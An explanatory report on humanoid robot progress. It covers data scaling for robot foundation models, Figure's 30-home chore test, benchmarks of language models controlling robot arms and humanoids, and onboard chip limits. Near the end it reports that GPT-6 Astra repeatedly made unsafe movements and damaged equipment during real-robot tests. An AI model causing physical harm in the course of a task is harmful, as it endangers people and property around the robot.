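Self-driving cars show the gap between a working demonstration and a reliable service. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. A US government competition in 2007 made the idea seem practical, and in 2012 he rode on a California highway in a forerunner of Waymo's self-driving taxis. Waymo served five US cities at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. By August 2026 it had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

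Company executives were far too optimistic about when self-driving cars would arrive. Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts from around 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. His own forecast seems too pessimistic. He had said that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, but he concedes that by the start of 2025 Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one. He doesn't count it, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck.

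In December 2025, a power cut that darkened traffic lights across San Francisco showed how much that help matters. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe. So many requests came in at once that the replies fell behind and cars blocked the streets. Humanoids could have the same problem. A robot that makes 1,000 grasps a day at 99.9 percent reliability needs help about once a day, so one person could look after many robots, as long as they don't all get stuck at once.

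The comparison with cars is not exact. A car that makes a mistake at speed can kill someone, whereas a robot folding laundry can usually stop, so humanoids might become useful at lower reliability. But a humanoid has around 80 joints by Brooks's estimate, compared with a car's three main controls, and it has to touch things to do its work, while a car has to avoid contact.

The history of self-driving cars supports Brooks's view of how long reliability takes, but not the idea that mechanical parts set the pace. The steering, engines and brakes of ordinary cars were good enough from the start, and the slow part was getting the software to cope with rare situations.

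## The case that AI models and training data decide

Many companies that train robot foundation models think robots today, like those cars, have good enough machinery but not good enough software. Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence, which develops models for other companies' robots, made this argument in *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview. He said that more than a decade ago, robots could already clean a whole house if a person teleoperated them. He accepts that robot hands have become much better in the last few years, and that better hands may allow a robot to do more. But he argues that a robot with simple grippers could have chopped vegetables long ago with intelligent enough software, and that even simple robots still do worse on their own than with a human operator.

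This is a weakest-link argument like Brooks's, but here the weakest link is AI, as in the invented example where AI started at 0.05. Physical Intelligence sells models rather than robots, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

### What a person can do with the same robot

*SAPS* (2026) tested Physical Intelligence's model π0.5 on a real robot. On its own, the model succeeded in 50 percent of attempts at moving a marker off a plate, 25 percent at closing a drawer and 5 percent at opening a cabinet door, an average of 27 percent. When a person shared control with the model, the average rose to 98 percent and the tasks took almost two minutes less. The motors and gripper were therefore good enough for nearly every attempt. Only one person took part, though, and the three tasks were simple.

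On some tasks the gap almost disappears. In *Teleopit* (2026), operators controlling a humanoid got it to pick up a bottle and put it in a box in 96 of 100 attempts. Two policies trained on those 96 successes then managed 18 and 19 out of 20 on their own. These policies had trained on exactly the task and setup of the test, while π0.5 is a general model, which may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. Hausman says that since π0, the company's first model, a policy has been able to learn more or less any task for which people can collect data, but that working in unfamiliar places and working well enough to be worth deploying are still open problems.

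Awkward controls can make a robot's body look worse than it is. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) compared several sets of controls on the same tasks. Operators took 67 seconds to scoop salt and 234 to fold a towel with virtual-reality controls, compared with 37 and 157 with the best alternative. Poor controls can also make a task look impossible. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) presents an interface that let operators install a light bulb and use a hammer with a robot hand, which they could not do reliably with any of the older interfaces tested. Policies trained on 50 demonstrations of each task then had some success on their own.

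Better controls also produce better training data. *The Missing Touch* (2026) introduced a display that let operators feel where and how an object pressed on the robot's fingers. The researchers trained one policy on peg-rolling demonstrations recorded with this feedback and another on demonstrations recorded without it. The first needed 13 attempts to succeed 12 times, and the second needed 19. With so few attempts, the difference in success could be chance, but the first policy was also clearly faster. The result complicates Hausman's argument a little, because new sensing hardware led to a better policy, and someone who measured only the policy would have credited the gain to AI.

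Teleoperation can also make the body look better than it is. A person may need several tries for each success, and a set of demonstrations hides this if the developers throw the failures away, as *Teleopit* did. A robot that needs four minutes to fold a towel is of little use to a laundry, even if it folds perfectly. A teleoperation session lasts minutes or hours, so it can't show whether a hand will survive a year of work. The argument is strongest for whether a robot can do a task at all, and much weaker for speed and durability.

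### What a scaling law predicts

If software is the bottleneck, the next question is how quickly it can improve. The companies base their optimism on scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to experiments, that predict how a model's error falls as developers add data, computation or model size. Language-model developers have used them for years to estimate what a larger training run will achieve before paying for it. In the version for data, the error *L* depends on the amount of data *D* and two constants, *D*ᶜ and α:

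*L* = (*D*ᶜ / *D*)^α

Every doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^−α, so the exponent α determines how much each doubling helps. If α is 0.3, a doubling cuts the error by 19 percent, and halving the error takes about 10 times as much data. If α is 0.1, a doubling cuts the error by 7 percent, and halving it takes 1,024 times as much. If the data grow exponentially, the error shrinks exponentially, but slowly when α is small.

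Robotics researchers found such patterns before the large commercial datasets existed. In 2024 Sartor and Thompson pooled results from hundreds of earlier papers and found that power laws, which are formulas of this kind, fitted many of the results. The same year Lin and colleagues reported that a policy's success in new places and with new objects roughly followed a power law in the number of different places and objects in its training data. They also found that extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping.

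The start-up Generalist took this to a much larger scale in November 2025. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings of people and devices handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company trained versions on different amounts of this data, adapted each to 16 sets of tasks such as building with Lego and packing fast food, and found that more data reduced the error on all 16. A power law fitted the results well enough for the company to forecast how a clothes-handling model would perform if trained on a billion recorded movements.

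The law held only for large models. Versions with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, stopped benefiting from more data early on, while versions with six or seven billion kept improving. A company that collected ten times as much data but kept the same small model might therefore gain very little, and a larger model needs more computing power. Generalist also found that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than the amount, so the number of hours is only a rough measure of a dataset's value.

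### Does a lower error mean more finished tasks?

The error in these laws is usually the next-action prediction error, the difference between the movement a model predicts and the movement in a recording it has not seen. Measuring it doesn't require running a robot. But a policy can have a small average error and still fail at a critical moment, such as when the fingers close on a glass. It can also have a large error because it grasps the glass from the other side, which may work just as well.

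Generalist therefore compared models on real robots without telling the evaluators which model they were testing. After the same 5.6 hours of task-specific data, models with more pretraining (general training before a model learns particular tasks) completed more tasks. The highest success rates, up to 99 percent on some tasks, came from combining the full pretraining with more than 550 hours of task data. Success rose as error fell, but the power law describes only the error, so it doesn't predict how many more tasks a robot will complete after the next doubling.

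The next model came out in April 2026, with a dataset of over 500,000 hours. Generalist's *GEN-1* gives these success rates on three tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. It folded a box in 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0, and could work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. The speed result fits Hausman's argument well, since software is often the reason robots are slow.

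The first step in the table, from 19 to 64 percent, shows how much pretraining matters. More data can't explain most of the second step, because the dataset only about doubled while the odds of success rose more than fiftyfold. Generalist had also changed its training methods, let the model learn from its own practice, and improved how it computes actions. The result still supports the view that AI is the deciding factor, but it is weak evidence that data alone is. Generalist also says that some other tasks it tried did not reach 99 percent.

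In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* introduced a model that can learn a simple task from one example. A person records a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, and the robot attempts the same task without further training. It succeeded 59 percent of the time across 10 tasks, and 83 percent after a very short round of training on five minutes of data per task. The tasks were short and the success rates modest, but the data needed to teach a robot something new had fallen from hours to seconds. The model had been in training for more than eight months, and its prediction error was still falling.

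### Figure's test in 30 homes

Figure builds its own humanoids but has bet even more heavily on data. Through an app called Index, it pays people around the world to film themselves doing chores and ordinary jobs. Software and human reviewers remove poor, fraudulent and repetitive clips. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that in four months people uploaded more than 16 million videos and earned $15 million, and that the company will spend over $1 billion on data and computing in the following year.

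In September 2026, Figure tested whether this helps a robot. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 腾讯科技, describes the test. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels there. It had trained the robots' policy, Helix 2.5, on Index and then on recordings of those three chores made elsewhere. The homes and objects were new to the policy. An attempt succeeded only if the robot finished the whole chore without a safety intervention by a person. For the living room, that meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys.

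The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent. A control policy with the same architecture, trained on the same recordings of the chores but not on Index, succeeded 9 percent of the time. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind, that both policies ran on the same hardware, and that none of the three chores made up more than 1.9 percent of the Index data, so the robot wasn't simply copying a large stock of videos of the same chores. Since only the pretraining differed, the experiment is strong evidence that human video can greatly improve a humanoid's work without any change to its body.

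The 9 percent baseline for the sixfold rise comes from a control that Figure trained from scratch for the comparison, not from an earlier product. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) nevertheless presents the rise as what the company gained in the first month of its billion-dollar plan. The previous model, Helix 02, started from a ready-made model that had learned from images and text. Helix 2.5 only matched Helix 02's success rate, but it did so with half as much data on the chores and in 30 unfamiliar homes instead of one familiar site, which is an important gain in where a robot can work.

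Results also differed between chores. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) gives success rates of 67 percent for making the bed, 62 percent for the towels and 40 percent for the toys. Much of the difference may come from the number of steps in each chore. If each of the 14 toys is an independent step, a 40 percent success rate means the robot handles about 94 percent of toys correctly. To handle all 14 correctly 90 percent of the time, it would need to handle more than 99 percent of toys correctly.

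Tony Zhao, who runs the competing household-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robot fails almost half the time, and said useful work requires reliability as well as generalization. Sunday reported 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding clothes. Each of those attempts involved one garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all in a basket, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing his own humanoid systems, said the results prove that robots can't generalize by imitating people. That seems too strong, because a robot that could not generalize at all would not have made 94 beds in homes it had never entered. But Zhao's objection stands, because a customer would probably not keep a robot that left the job unfinished almost half the time.

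Figure also reported a scaling law. It trained four models on one, two, four and eight portions of Index data, keeping model size and later training the same, and the error in predicting the robot's next action fell smoothly with each doubling. Figure used the first three models to predict the fourth's error and missed by only 0.54 percent of the total change across the four. The forecast is impressive, but it reaches only one doubling ahead. Figure reported success at chores only for training with no Index data and with the full amount, so the results don't show whether each doubling adds as many finished chores as the last. If most of the rise to 56 percent came from the first portion of data, the next eightfold increase might add much less.

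The experiment also does not show at what point the robot's body will limit its performance. The same robot improved from 9 to 56 percent, so its hardware clearly was not holding the control policy back. The remaining failures could still come partly from the fingers, the cameras or the robot's size in a narrow bedroom. Figure could test this by having people teleoperate the robot through the same chores in the same homes.

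### The 100,000-year data gap

In August 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in Science Robotics about a "100,000-year data gap", roughly the time a person would need to read all the text used to train a large language model. Someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would read about 13 trillion words in that time. By comparison, Generalist's half a million hours of recordings would take 57 years to play.

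Generalist headed one part of its GEN-0 announcement "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company was then adding more than 10,000 hours of data a week, and its growth to over 500,000 hours five months later fits that rate. The total doubled in about half a year, but growth at a fixed weekly rate is linear, so Generalist would have to collect more every week to keep doubling every six months. Collecting data by teleoperation is slower. According to a daily.dev summary of a company talk, Physical Intelligence had gone from 3,800 to just over 10,000 hours of successful demonstrations.

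Figure's collection is growing much faster. When the company announced Index, people were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, or about 300,000 hours a week, which is more than GEN-0's whole dataset. At that rate, Figure would need about 56 years to collect 100,000 years of video. The company says it is on a path to 100 times that rate, which would cut the time to less than seven months. By late September the rate had nearly doubled to 55 minutes a second, according to Koetsier. These figures count uploads before filtering, so the amount useful for training must be smaller.

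Goldberg's comparison is rough. An hour of video contains far more raw information than an hour of reading, though much of it is repetitive, and nobody knows how much data a robot needs. More fundamentally, he objects that the fast ways of collecting data leave out what a robot must learn. A video shows a hand turning a key but doesn't record the exact movements in three dimensions, or the forces that Brooks thinks are essential.

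Experiments with human data partly answer this. *TouchBridge* (2026) trained policies for four tasks on either 60 human demonstrations, converted for the robot, or 60 teleoperated ones. The policies succeeded 72.5 percent of the time with the human data and 77.5 percent with the robot data. Since people demonstrate a task much faster with their own hands, an hour spent collecting human data may well be more useful than an hour of teleoperation. But the *TouchBridge* method also uses touch data, which phone video lacks. Generalist has people wear recording devices or use handheld grippers, so it gets a more direct record of their movements than Figure does from video. Helix 2.5 shows that video can work for towels and toys, but not yet that it can work for keys and screws.

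A second reply is simulation, where the amount of practice depends mainly on computing power. Figure trained the balance controller of Helix 02 in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once. Even if each ran no faster than real time, they would produce about 23 years of practice an hour and fill Goldberg's gap in six months. The controller worked on real robots without further training. For walking and balance, the data gap has more or less closed. Handling objects is harder to simulate, because the simulator has to reproduce how cloth folds and how a finger slips. Generalist used no simulated data to pretrain GEN-1.5. *Scalable Sim-to-Real Learning for General-Purpose Humanoid Skills*, a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, argues that scaling any single ingredient, such as simulation, human motion or good control methods, won't produce a general-purpose humanoid on its own.

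Goldberg favours a third source of data, which is robots collecting it while they do real jobs. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough for that work, and he co-founded a company that makes package-sorting robots this way. Physical Intelligence uses a version of this approach with robots that pack orders in customers' warehouses. A person steps in when the model fails, and the corrections become training data for the next model. Hausman says the cost of such data is "basically negative", because customers pay for the work. His colleague Sergey Levine told Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, that once robots are useful enough to deploy, they will improve from experience. In 2025 Levine's median estimate for a robot that can run a household by itself was five years.

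Working robots record the forces and mistakes that video of people misses, but there are still very few working robots. Figure had built more than 350 of its current model by September 2026. At 20 hours a day, 350 robots would need over 340 years to gather 100,000 years of experience, while 100,000 robots would need about 14 months.

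## How fast AI control of robots is improving

Developers of robot foundation models improve them largely by collecting more data. In autumn 2026, though, the largest measured gains came from coding agents, built mainly for software and office work. A year earlier, few people would have tested one as a robot's only controller. Estimates of how fast AI control is improving now depend heavily on how much weight one gives these few months and on what one counts as improvement.

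### The Robot Intelligence Index

Playground combines results from several benchmarks into its Robot Intelligence Index, which gives each policy a single rating. Ratings suit robotics because each test is extremely expensive to run and a tournament needs fewer tests, as *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains. The gaps between ratings add up, so two policies can be compared even if nobody has tested them together. If policy A has 10-to-1 odds of outscoring B on the same benchmark, and B has the same odds against C, then A rates 800 points above C and should have 100-to-1 odds of outscoring it.

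The baseline is π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, which rates about 1,250. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, rates 2,051, so its odds of beating π0 are about 100 to 1. The leading policy's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months over the two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September.

The five-month figure already includes the recent jump. Progress in the year before it was slower, as Playground's other results show:

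| Measure | August 2025 to August 2026 | The next three months |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's odds of outscoring a fixed rival | 2.4 times as high | more than 9 times as high |
| The same odds on precision tasks | no measurable progress | 21 times as high |
| Share of tasks the best policy completes at least 80% of the time | 17% to 25% | 25% to 43% |

Most of the jump came from two language models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which raised the top rating by 281 points in eight days. GPT-6.2 Astra now ranks first and Claude Fable 5.2 second. Dedicated robot models are still improving, but on the slower two-year trend.

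That slower trend is still fast for robotics. In September 2025, Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoids, such as opening a door with a key, and expected them to take years. According to Scientific American, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, using its own robot models.

### Odds and finished tasks

A policy can consistently outscore another and still fail most of the time. Suppose two policies each make 200 attempts at a hard benchmark, and one succeeds in 2 while the other succeeds in 20. The second would almost certainly win again in a repeat of the test, but it fails in 90% of its attempts.

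This is roughly the situation on the hardest tasks of RoboDojo-RC, the real-robot benchmark where the best language model finishes one task in ten. Each completed task costs about $115 and takes about 30 minutes, counting the failed attempts. If failures take as long as successes, a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50, so failed attempts take up most of the 30 minutes.

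The share of tasks that a robot does reliably is closer to what users care about, but it misses gains that don't cross the cutoff for reliability. A task that goes from 75 to 85 percent success counts as a new success, while one that goes from 5 to 70 percent doesn't count at all. By this measure, the best policies gained 18 percentage points in three months after gaining 8 in a year, which is about nine times as fast per month, so the acceleration isn't just a product of the rating scale. But ability rose much less than the ratings suggest. Going from 25 to 43 percent multiplies the odds that a robot does a given task reliably by about 2.3, while the odds of outscoring a rival rose more than ninefold.

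Playground projects that if the pace since September holds for another year, the top system will finish about nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks. At the two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter. In the first projection, the odds of outscoring a rival grow about 1,350-fold over the year, while the odds of finishing a task grow 81-fold, from 9 to 1 against to 9 to 1 in favour. The odds of finishing a task therefore grow roughly as the 0.6 power of the odds of outscoring a rival. Using the five-week doubling in the odds of outscoring a rival as the growth of AI in Musk's formula would overstate how quickly robots get more work done.

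Even if the optimistic projection holds, a robot that takes 3 minutes and $12 of AI per task would use $240 of AI an hour to complete 20 tasks. Most people earn far less than that an hour for tidying or packing, so the price per attempt would have to fall too.

### Understanding the task and carrying it out

The clearest evidence that a better model alone can improve a robot comes from tests on the benchmark introduced in *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let language models control the benchmark's two simulated arms without a pretrained robot policy. At each turn the model looked at three camera images and chose where to move the grippers, and ordinary software worked out the joint angles. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, succeeded in 472 of 2,100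 attempts, or 22.5 percent, a higher rate than any of the 40 dedicated policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, managed 0.9 percent with the same arms, cameras and software.

The average hides large differences between kinds of task. These are the success rates of GPT-6 Astra and DM0.5, the best of the dedicated policies:

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
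| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

GPT-6 Astra was good at working out what to do. It arranged numbered objects to make the largest possible number in 60 percent of attempts, while no dedicated policy reached 5 percent. But it built a tower in only 2 percent of attempts, compared with 79 percent for the best dedicated policy, and it never managed to insert tubes into a rack. The comparison slightly favours the language models, because they received a written description of each task and its scoring, and the dedicated policies didn't.

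Showing GPT-6 Astra how to do a task did not help. In a matched set of 340 attempts, its success rate was 22.9 percent without a demonstration, 17.9 percent with one in images and 12.9 percent with one in text. Generalist's GEN-1.5, by contrast, can learn a simple task from a single example. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-6 Astra may already have understood most of the tasks but lacked the precision to do them, or that it may have copied positions from the demonstration that were wrong for the new scene, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

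The same split between understanding and handling appears on RoboColiseum, the source of the cooking-pot test. RoboColiseum is a simulated benchmark with 78 tasks that opened in August 2026 (机器之心, *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马*, 2026). *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on it. The models scored between 86 and 99 out of 100 for following instructions, but only 39 to 47 for general manipulation, while the leading dedicated policies scored 63 to 66. Most of the failures came from a poor understanding of how to hold or use an object.

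Those results came from simple grippers. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra use hands with 20 controllable finger joints each, it couldn't grip a bowl firmly, even after they gave it the positions of the fingers and palm. The model had also scored zero at stacking bowls with simple grippers, so the extra joints brought no visible gain on this task.

Neither language-model agents nor dedicated robot-control models lead on every benchmark. Language-model agents hold the top two places on a simulated benchmark run by Nvidia, with 86.0 and 57.1 percent, while the best dedicated model scores 51.0 percent. However, 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reports that a dedicated model from the Chinese company Manifold AI took first place on RoboDojo's main simulated leaderboard with 36.05 percent, ahead of entries from OpenAI, Nvidia and Physical Intelligence. The report appeared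 on 1 December, eight days after Playground put two language models at the top of its index.

### A humanoid in simulation

Most of these tests use robot arms at a table. Artificial Analysis also began with a real robot arm, in AA-Robotics, but its November 2026 benchmark, AA-Robotics-Sim, uses a simulated G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands. The ten tasks range from playing a toy piano to watering plants. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with a score of 71.0 and 61 full successes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 with 43 full successes, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7 with 41.

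Every model had mastered walking. GPT-6.2 Astra was also perfect at playing the piano, adding numbers on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But all the models together got a dish into the dishwasher rack in only 5 of 90 episodes, and they never got any laundry into the washing machine.

Piano keys and abacus beads stay in place and need only a push. A dish has to stay in the hand while the robot carries and turns it, and laundry changes shape as the robot lifts it. These differences probably explain part of the gap, but the conveyor task also required careful placement, so precision alone doesn't explain it. The simulated hand may also be badly suited to plates and cloth. Every model in the test controlled the same body, so the results can't separate the effects of poor control from those of a poor hand. Having a person teleoperate the same simulated robot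 might help separate them.

A system can therefore average 71 and still fail almost completely at the chores people most want a humanoid to do. Scores can be even lower on tests based on real jobs. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that both leading language models scored zero on manipulation in Robots' Last Exam, which includes making coffee and milk tea.

### The software around the model

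*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier coding agents often relied on ready-made functions, which made it hard to tell how much of the ability was the agent's own. Smaller choices also affect performance. In *RUIBench* (2026), letting agents write whole programs raised the success rate by 11.0 percentage points for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but by only 2.7 for OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code's programs combined several actions and often checked the result, while a typical Codex program was a single line.

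Huang and colleagues measured a similar effect by removing one kind of information at a time. With all the information, GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 simple tasks, such as picking up a block of a given colour. Without a description of the gripper's shape, it completed 7, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 68 minutes. Ten tasks are too few to measure the loss exactly, but the extra time is hard to dismiss. Some of the progress on leaderboards may therefore come from people learning how to connect these models to robots. Better connections can't explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, where both models were connected in the same way.

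The times also show how slow this way of controlling a robot can be. Half an hour to pick up a block is acceptable in a simulator that waits while the model thinks. Anthropic paused its simulator between model calls because many tests would otherwise have failed just from the models' slow reactions. It also found in July 2026 that language models couldn't control a humanoid without a pretrained policy.

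For some jobs, an agent can avoid the delay by doing its thinking in advance. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program for each of eight tasks on a real two-armed robot, including plugging in a charger and taking the cap off a bottle. The model could request demonstrations and try things in simulation. The researchers then froze the programs and ran each one 30 times. The robot succeeded in 221 of 240 trials without help from the model, as EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports.

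This arrangement spreads the cost of the language model over every later use of the program, so a job that a robot repeats thousands of times could be cheap. It also suggests that direct control understates how well these models can do precise tasks, since GPT-6 Astra failed to plug in a phone when it steered the robot step by step on RoboColiseum. However, the models and robots differed. Each program also handled only the task the agent wrote it for, which makes the approach more useful in a factory than in an unfamiliar kitchen.

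Agents have also become faster at writing such programs. In August 2025, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, had two teams of Anthropic employees program a four-legged robot and gave one team access to Claude Opus 4.1. The team with Claude got more done and worked faster. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) reports that by June 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest team on the tasks the teams had completed. This is a gain in programming speed, not in how quickly or reliably a robot moves.

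### Why the newest models moved ahead

Coding agents control robots through code, so models that program better should also control robots better. Playground compared 21 language models on its own index and on 13 coding benchmarks, and found a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. General improvement in the models was probably enough to explain much of the earlier progress. On Anthropic's own robot-control tests, for example, the combined score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview.

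The newest leaders rate higher than their coding scores predict. Playground fitted a trend to models released before October, and GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above it, while Claude Fable 5.2 rates 190 points above. The gaps are still 362 and 186 points when the trend also accounts for general intelligence scores.

A gap of 382 points corresponds to odds of about 9 to 1 and is nearly as large as the whole gain since August. A model with GPT-6.2 Astra's coding ability that was exactly on the trend would have odds of about 11 to 1 against π0, roughly what the leader had three months earlier. Better coding alone would therefore have produced almost no acceleration.

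Playground believes that AI companies have begun to train their models specifically for robot use, but says public results can't yet identify the cause. The differences between companies fit this explanation. GPT-6.2 Astra's average coding percentile was 86, up from 79 for GPT-6 Astra, and its robot rating was 317 points higher. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon improved much more on coding, to 84 from Gemini 4 Argon's 64, but its robot rating was only 70 points higher. Better vision or a better sense of space could produce the same pattern, because coding benchmarks test neither.

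The explanation affects what to expect next. If general training drives robot skill, robots will keep improving as a side effect of the much larger effort to build better language models. If the gains come from robot training, the companies may be making the easy improvements first and may later face the same data shortage as everyone else. Some of the training may also closely resemble the benchmarks, which would raise scores more than the ability to do unfamiliar work.

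### How far the trend can go

The five-week doubling time depends heavily on two releases in eight days. From September until early November, four policies in turn held the lead at odds of around 20 to 1 against π0. Claude Fable 5.2 then raised the odds to 50 to 1, and GPT-6.2 Astra raised them to 104 to 1. A curve fitted the day before Claude Fable 5.2 came out would have shown much slower growth since September. The two releases are good evidence of a large step forward, but they only weakly support a steady rate of improvement.

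The underlying benchmark evidence is also limited. itcanthink notes in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* that robotics has many benchmarks but few up-to-date leaderboards. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) adds that studies of GPT-6-Astra typically cover one family of benchmarks, one ability or one set of control software, and that their results are not always consistent.

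Mistakes also matter more on real robots than in simulation. Zhang and colleagues stopped their real-robot tests of GPT-6 Astra after it repeatedly made unsafe movements and damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. Robocurve, a start-up that tests models on physical robots, warns on its Y Combinator page that models that do well in simulation can do much worse in the real world. For this reason, the result of one in ten on RoboDojo-RC's hardest tasks is a better guide to present ability than any of the simulated averages.

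The tests also differ from a humanoid's job, because the index mostly measures arms with simple grippers, while a humanoid has to keep its balance and use more complicated hands. The autumn results show that AI control can improve very quickly on fixed hardware, which supports the view that software has been holding robots back, but it may not improve as fast with the hands that Tesla and others are trying to build.

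The next few months should help settle which trend is right. On the fast trend, the best policy would rate about 250 points above GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of January 2027, compared with only about 60 points above it on the two-year trend.

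## How much faster chips help a robot

The language models that lead the robot benchmarks run in data centres, on chips that no robot could carry. Developers train other policies in data centres too, but most of those must then run on a small chip inside the robot. Faster training chips and faster onboard chips therefore help in different ways, and the two kinds of chip have improved at very different rates.

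### Training chips

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Robot developers compete with everyone else for those chips, so the estimate describes what they could rent or buy, not what they use.

Robot developers probably use fairly little computing to train their models. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 has 3.62 billion parameters, according to Barlark's *Ash Fits on the Robot. The Benchmark Lead Is Mostly Homework* (2026), an AI-written article on a technology site. MiniMax M4, a language model released in December 2026, has 2.74 trillion, about 750 times as many. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters in use multiplied by the amount of data. Many large language models use only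 some of their parameters for each word, which narrows the gap, but they also learn from far more data. Robot developers often save computing by starting from a model that has already learned from images and text.

A well-funded robot company limited mainly by training computing could rent many times as much today, without waiting for faster chips. Simulation is an exception, because the amount of virtual practice depends directly on computing. Model size may become another exception. Generalist's larger models kept learning from additional data after its one-billion-parameter versions had stopped, so developers who collect more data will want larger models, which the robot then has to run.

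### What limits the onboard chip

A policy has to fit in the chip's memory, with room left for camera images and the robot's other software. At two bytes per parameter, π0.5 takes up 7.2 gigabytes (GB) before it receives any images. The original model ran out of memory on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small robot computer with 8 GB. A faster processor with the same memory would not have prevented this.

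Once the policy fits, the next limit is often memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read data from memory. Each time data pass through the network, the chip has to read the parameters, so

passes per second ≤ bandwidth / bytes read per pass

A chip running a model with 7 billion parameters at one byte each must read 7 GB from memory per pass. Nvidia lists a memory bandwidth of 204.8 GB a second for its Jetson AGX Orin and 273 GB a second for the newer Jetson AGX Thor, which it designed with humanoids in mind. Orin can therefore manage at most 29 passes a second and Thor at most 39, however quickly they calculate. Storing each parameter in half a byte would double both limits, though the heavier rounding can make the model less accurate.

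Thor's arithmetic speed would allow far more passes. A pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a small piece of text or image), or 14 billion operations per token for this model. Thor is rated at 517 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, enough for almost 37,000 single-token passes a second, so a model that writes one word at a time leaves nearly all of the chip's arithmetic units idle.

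A robot policy processes whole camera images, so the chip can read the parameters once for all the image tokens together and do more arithmetic per read. At about 950 tokens per pass, arithmetic and memory bandwidth limit Thor equally. With more tokens, arithmetic is the tighter limit. A policy with several cameras could be above or below that number, depending on how many tokens it uses for each image.

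The difference between Orin and Thor therefore depends on the measure used. The last row of the table shows how fast each computer ran GR00T N1.5, Nvidia's vision-language-action model for humanoids (Maheshwari, 2025, *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*).

| | AGX Orin | AGX Thor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline operations per second | 275 trillion | 2,070 trillion | 7.5 times |
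| Memory | 64 GB | 128 GB | 2 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 204.8 GB/s | 273 GB/s | 1.3 times |
| Maximum power | 60 W | 130 W | 2.2 times |
| GR00T N1.5 outputs per second | 15.2 | 41.5 | 2.7 times |

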